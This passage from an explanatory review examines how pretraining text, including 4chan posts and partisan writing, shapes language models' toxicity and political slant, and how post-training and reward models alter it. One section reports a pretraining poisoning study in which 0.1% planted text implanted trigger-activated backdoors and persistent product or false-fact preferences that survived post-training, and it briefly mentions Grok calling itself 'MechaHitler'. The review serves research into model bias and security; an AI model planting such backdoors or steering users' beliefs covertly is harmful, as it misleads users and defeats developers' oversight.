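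They then pretrained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, adding from zero to 25% 4chan posts. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal state of the model trained with the most 4chan text than from that of the clean model. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the classifiers were highly accurate on more parts of the model. Steering, which pushes the internal state away from toxicity while the model writes, relies on those parts. The table shows the toxicity of the models' text for one set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

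| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean corpus | Corpus with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the corpus. The toxic text did little to improve the results of supervised fine-tuning, and without any correction it made the model worse. It helped only when someone knew what to suppress and used a suitable method.

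The same mechanism might work for political slant, since a model trained on more propaganda may represent it more clearly. But a developer who wants political balance can't just push the model in one direction, as with reducing toxicity, and has to decide where to stop. The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, so these models also trained on a lot of political argument. Li and colleagues measured toxicity but not political stance, so their study can't show whether the posts skewed the models' politics or made such a skew easier to correct.

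Their result may help explain why the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs improved so much in post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour can make it easier to target later.

### Leaving a subject out

Filtering a subject out of pretraining is the opposite approach, and it works well for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, with a strict filter that removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining. *DETER* (2026), a paper on tamper resistance, cites evidence that filtering out text on biological threats can remain effective even after extensive fine-tuning to restore the knowledge. It also cites a finding that filtering individual tokens removes unwanted knowledge with less loss of useful knowledge, and works better in larger models.

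A model can probably guess a political opinion from text on other subjects, though it can't easily reconstruct a laboratory procedure that way. If a developer removed every document about immigration, users would still ask about it, and the model might answer with the views that usually accompany what it learned about crime or welfare. Removing those documents would also remove the text that counters such guesses. Filtering out only one side's articles would avoid that problem, but the filter would have to detect slant, which is much harder than recognising a subject.

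In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out most writing about AI reduced bad choices, but adding examples of good behaviour reduced them more. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so it probably removed a lot of harmless material.

### What decides between spread, containment and control

How far a slant spreads seems to depend partly on the other text in training. Graham and colleagues' mixing experiment supports this, although Chen and colleagues still found a large shift with 50 times as much ordinary data. Ordinary instructions may do little to limit the spread if few of them concern politics. Text on the other political subjects should limit it more, which would make a slant more likely to stay within its original subject in pretraining than in fine-tuning. This text would help least on new or obscure questions, where the corpus has little to counter what the model infers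 from neighbouring subjects.

Whether a slant spreads also depends on how good a clue one view is to another. Economic opinions evidently are good clues to other views, but a preference for Southern football teams wasn't in Terry's experiment. A slant becomes easier to control only if the model has a clear internal representation of it, which more one-sided text might provide, and a developer acts on it.

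The evidence that a political slant spreads to subjects the training didn't cover comes from fine-tuning and simulated feedback. Feng and colleagues came closer to pretraining. They showed that further training on partisan text changed how models detected hate speech and misinformation, but their text covered many political subjects. None of these studies showed a political slant spreading, staying contained or becoming easier to control in a model pretrained from scratch. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in whether the articles about taxes are one-sided or neutral, and then ask both models about immigration and the courts.

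## What post-training removes and what it leaves

A slant that a model learns in pretraining may never reach its users, because developers then train the model to behave like an assistant. The averaging argument's last premise is that this later training overwrites the effects of scraped text. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the added text's effect in Graf and colleagues' largest model, but part of the effect survived in *Alignment Pretraining*.

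### Two steps and their gaps

In the first step of post-training, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Training on a balanced reply about the Velda Dam would make balanced replies about the dam more likely. But even a few million dialogues can't cover every official, border dispute and local protest discussed on the web. Even among the Chinese conversations in WildChat, one source of such dialogues, few are about Chinese politics.

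In the second step, the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Often a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and gives every answer a score. The developer then trains the assistant to score highly without moving too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this step as

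$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *r* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *β* sets how much the scores count, and *Z<sub>x</sub>* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers *a* and *b*, *Z<sub>x</sub>* cancels:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(b\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(b\mid x)}\times e^{\beta\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}$$

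Preference training therefore multiplies the odds that the model already had. Suppose a model praises the dam 80% of the time and gives a balanced answer 20% of the time, and the balanced answer's advantage in score, times *β*, is 2. Training then raises the balanced answer's share to 65%. If the model had started with 98% praise, the same advantage would raise that share only from 2% to 13%. If the reward model scores praise and balance equally, perhaps because nobody compared answers about dams, the odds don't change.

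Real reward models generalise, so one that gives high scores to balanced answers about abortion may also do so for balanced answers about dams. This is less certain to carry over to other languages. In the experiment with Chinese state news, the slant remained after fine-tuning that was almost entirely in English, and fine-tuning in Chinese reduced it somewhat.

The form of a question can matter as well as its subject. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a study in which models showed little prejudice when a text mentioned race, but substantial bias when the only clue to race was the use of African American English. This hidden bias was especially strong in models fine-tuned with human feedback. A chatbot could likewise learn to answer "Is this government democratic?" carefully and still write a glowing school essay about the same government.

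### Planted behaviours after post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* whether the effects of planted text last through post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was planted to produce one of four behaviours. They then put each model through both steps of post-training and compared it with a model trained without planted text.

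| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger phrase | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the text of the prompt | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring one product, or one wrong answer, in a comparison | No | Persisted |

The simplest behaviour, producing gibberish, also persisted when the planted text was only 0.001% of the tokens. The researchers didn't test the other behaviours with smaller amounts of planted text than in the main experiment.

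In the one failure, safety training had little to remove, because the models couldn't reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before it. The published version of Zhang, Rando and colleagues' paper gives this explanation, correcting their 2024 preprint, which said that ordinary safety training overwrote the behaviour.

The comparisons came closest to implanting an opinion or belief. Some planted text favoured one brand over another, such as HP printers over Epson, and some stated a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. On new questions about the same pairs, models trained on this text gave the planted answer the higher probability more often than clean models did, even after post-training. The effect didn't require a trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asked about those pairs.

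This result seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed most of a similar preference. The two teams used different post-training data, and Graf and colleagues' largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues' post-training used general conversations and safety examples, which presumably included very little about printers. If so, their result shows that a belief can survive post-training that doesn't address it.

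Before post-training, the team judged the models only from sample answers, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect post-training removed. The dose was also large. A source would need about 5.9 million articles of 1,000 tokens each to make up 0.1% of Olmo 3's main corpus. These models trained on about 5% as much text as the full Olmo models of the time, and their post-training was much simpler than a commercial chatbot's.

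### Political stance before and after post-training

Ceron and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of political stance across training stages, measuring Olmo 3 as a base model and after each step of post-training. The model's stances on eight policy issues kept the same direction throughout and differed only in strength. The base model was the least consistent, with no statistically significant stance on two of the issues.

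Olmo 3's post-training data leaned further left than its pretraining data. The dialogues included 6.28 left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one, and the ratio in the preference data was 4.46, compared with less than 2 in both pretraining corpora. Stances were significantly stronger in the dialogues than in the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and in the preference data on three.

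Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model's stance already matches its training data after pretraining. That is a fair reading of the base model's answers, but it doesn't show that the finished assistant's stance comes from scraped text. Both stages pushed the model in the same direction, so post-training could have replaced the original lean with a similar one. To separate the two effects, someone would have to post-train the same base model on right-leaning data.

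In other comparisons, post-training plays a larger role. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models were often fairly neutral, while versions trained to follow instructions leaned further left on economic and cultural questions. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research similarly. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models tended to lean right and moved left with fine-tuning.

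Post-training can also reverse a model's political lean on a single question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found such reversals in Llama models, most clearly on a question about state security. The paper's bias measure depends partly on how well a model predicts individual people's answers, which makes the reversals harder to interpret.

A base model whose answers are neutral on average can still give one-sided answers to individual prompts. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and a sentence about what abortion access should be with "a right, not a privilege". Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it wrote in the voice of that conservative think tank.

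The mixture formula predicts this behaviour, and such one-sided answers can average to a score near the centre. Base models also often fail to follow a questionnaire's instructions, and inconsistent answers pull the average towards zero. A base model's score near the centre is therefore poor evidence that its corpus was balanced or that all of the assistant's lean came after pretraining.

### Partisan patterns behind neutral answers

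After post-training, Tam's model behaved very differently, and Tam found its text balanced on every political prompt. It called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against it, and it described Medicare for All without praising or attacking it. These results support the premise that post-training can suppress partisanship learned from the pretraining corpus.

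Tam then examined what had changed inside the model. On the 84 prompts, the base model's positions along the partisan direction from Tam's earlier work spanned a range more than four times as wide as the assistant's. The direction comes from the assistant, so the base model's positions don't reliably show which side it is on. Tam also identified five smaller components that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some were occasionally active in the base model, but none was active in the assistant on any prompt.

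To test whether these components affected the text, Tam strengthened two of them while the models wrote. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when Tam strengthened the anti-Biden component, and "a moral imperative" when Tam strengthened a component for progressive advocacy. The assistant's descriptions stayed balanced both times.

Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the partisan patterns and the text but left the patterns in place. But post-training may only have made the assistant harder to push, because pushing along the whole partisan direction can still reverse its stance. At the same setting, that push moves the model's partisan score about eight times as far as strengthening the anti-Biden component does.

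Tam worries that a long conversation could have a similar effect if the model infers the user's politics and adapts to them, but the study didn't test this. A hidden partisan pattern also isn't a skew if the default answers stay balanced. Most developers want a model that has learned both parties' arguments and sets them out fairly.

The study covers one fairly small model and mostly American controversies, the subjects a developer is most likely to have trained for balance on. Tam also argues that the left lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a choice. Forced choices can't be the whole explanation, because IssueBench found consistent leanings in free-form writing too. An assistant that gives both sides of an issue when asked to finish a sentence may still lean one way when a user asks it for a blog post.

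### The lean of reward models

Post-training can add its own political lean if the reward model has one. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest reward model had the largest lean, although the three also differed in their training data. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, so the left-leaning ones may have been better written or more moderate.

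The people who judged the answers are the most obvious possible source of the left lean, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without preference data. They trained Pythia base models to score true statements above false ones on subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing political examples. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes.

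Fulay and colleagues checked whether superficial features of the wording explained this and found that they probably did for only one of the four datasets. They suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which facts are politically charged. If accurate climate science often appears alongside left-wing policy in a corpus, a reward model that learns to favour the science may come to favour the policy as well.

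Christian and colleagues found more direct evidence that reward models carry over values from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the team compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used many phrasings of a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and recorded the score each model gave to every possible reply. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based one favored variations of "Love".

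The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma models before any post-training. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and persisted. So a developer who uses preference training to correct a model may be relying on a reward model that has itself inherited values from pretraining.

How far this extends to party politics is unknown, because the team measured values such as achievement, loyalty and care rather than left-right leanings. Llama and Gemma also differ in both design and training text, so the comparison doesn't trace the values to particular documents. But it does weaken the idea that post-training acts independently of pretraining and can cancel its influence.

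### Drifting back towards pretraining

Even where post-training works, further training may undo its effects. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) claims that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretraining behaviour. Under the paper's theory, training on new data worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, the model should lose its fit to the post-training data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining corpus.

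They tested this in two ways. First, they fine-tuned three Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, saved a version of each at three points, and collected each version's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 1%. Second, they trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better but declined faster before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

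*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the theory and extends it to individual examples, arguing that those furthest from the model's current predictions do most to pull it back. There are good reasons to be more sceptical of the theory. The mathematics assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and text that comes last tends to count for more. In the first experiment, the two directions used different sets of answers, so a lower loss may only mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict. In the second, the new data taught the opposite of the old, so the model may have been learning to write negative reviews rather than returning to an earlier state.

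Ji and colleagues note that the theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they lacked the resources to test it across all of pretraining and post-training. They also didn't measure political stance. A fairer test for ideological text would be to train an assistant that answers neutrally on something unrelated, such as customer-service conversations, and check whether the slant of its base model returns.

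Most people use a chatbot whose weights only the developer can change, so this kind of drift matters mainly for open models that other companies adapt. It could matter a good deal there, because a company that adapts a model to answer questions about refunds has little reason to test the model's answers about a foreign government.

### Developers' instructions and tests

The developer's instructions can change a chatbot's politics without retraining, as they did in 2025 when Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yet Grok later described the immigration agent's shooting of a driver much as its rivals did, so instructions don't determine every answer. They can also change overnight, so an audit of Grok from one month may not reflect its answers the next, even if the underlying model is the same.

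Developers also measure political balance themselves. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites a test that OpenAI published in 2025, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic has published measurements of even-handedness for Claude and rival models. Such tests are useful because developers know their own models well, but each company chooses the questions, the definition of balance and the grader, all of which can affect the scores.

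A good score is also weak evidence about pretraining, because it reflects everything the developer did afterwards. The language of the test matters just as much, since a company that tested its model only in English would miss the more favourable answers about China's government that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese.
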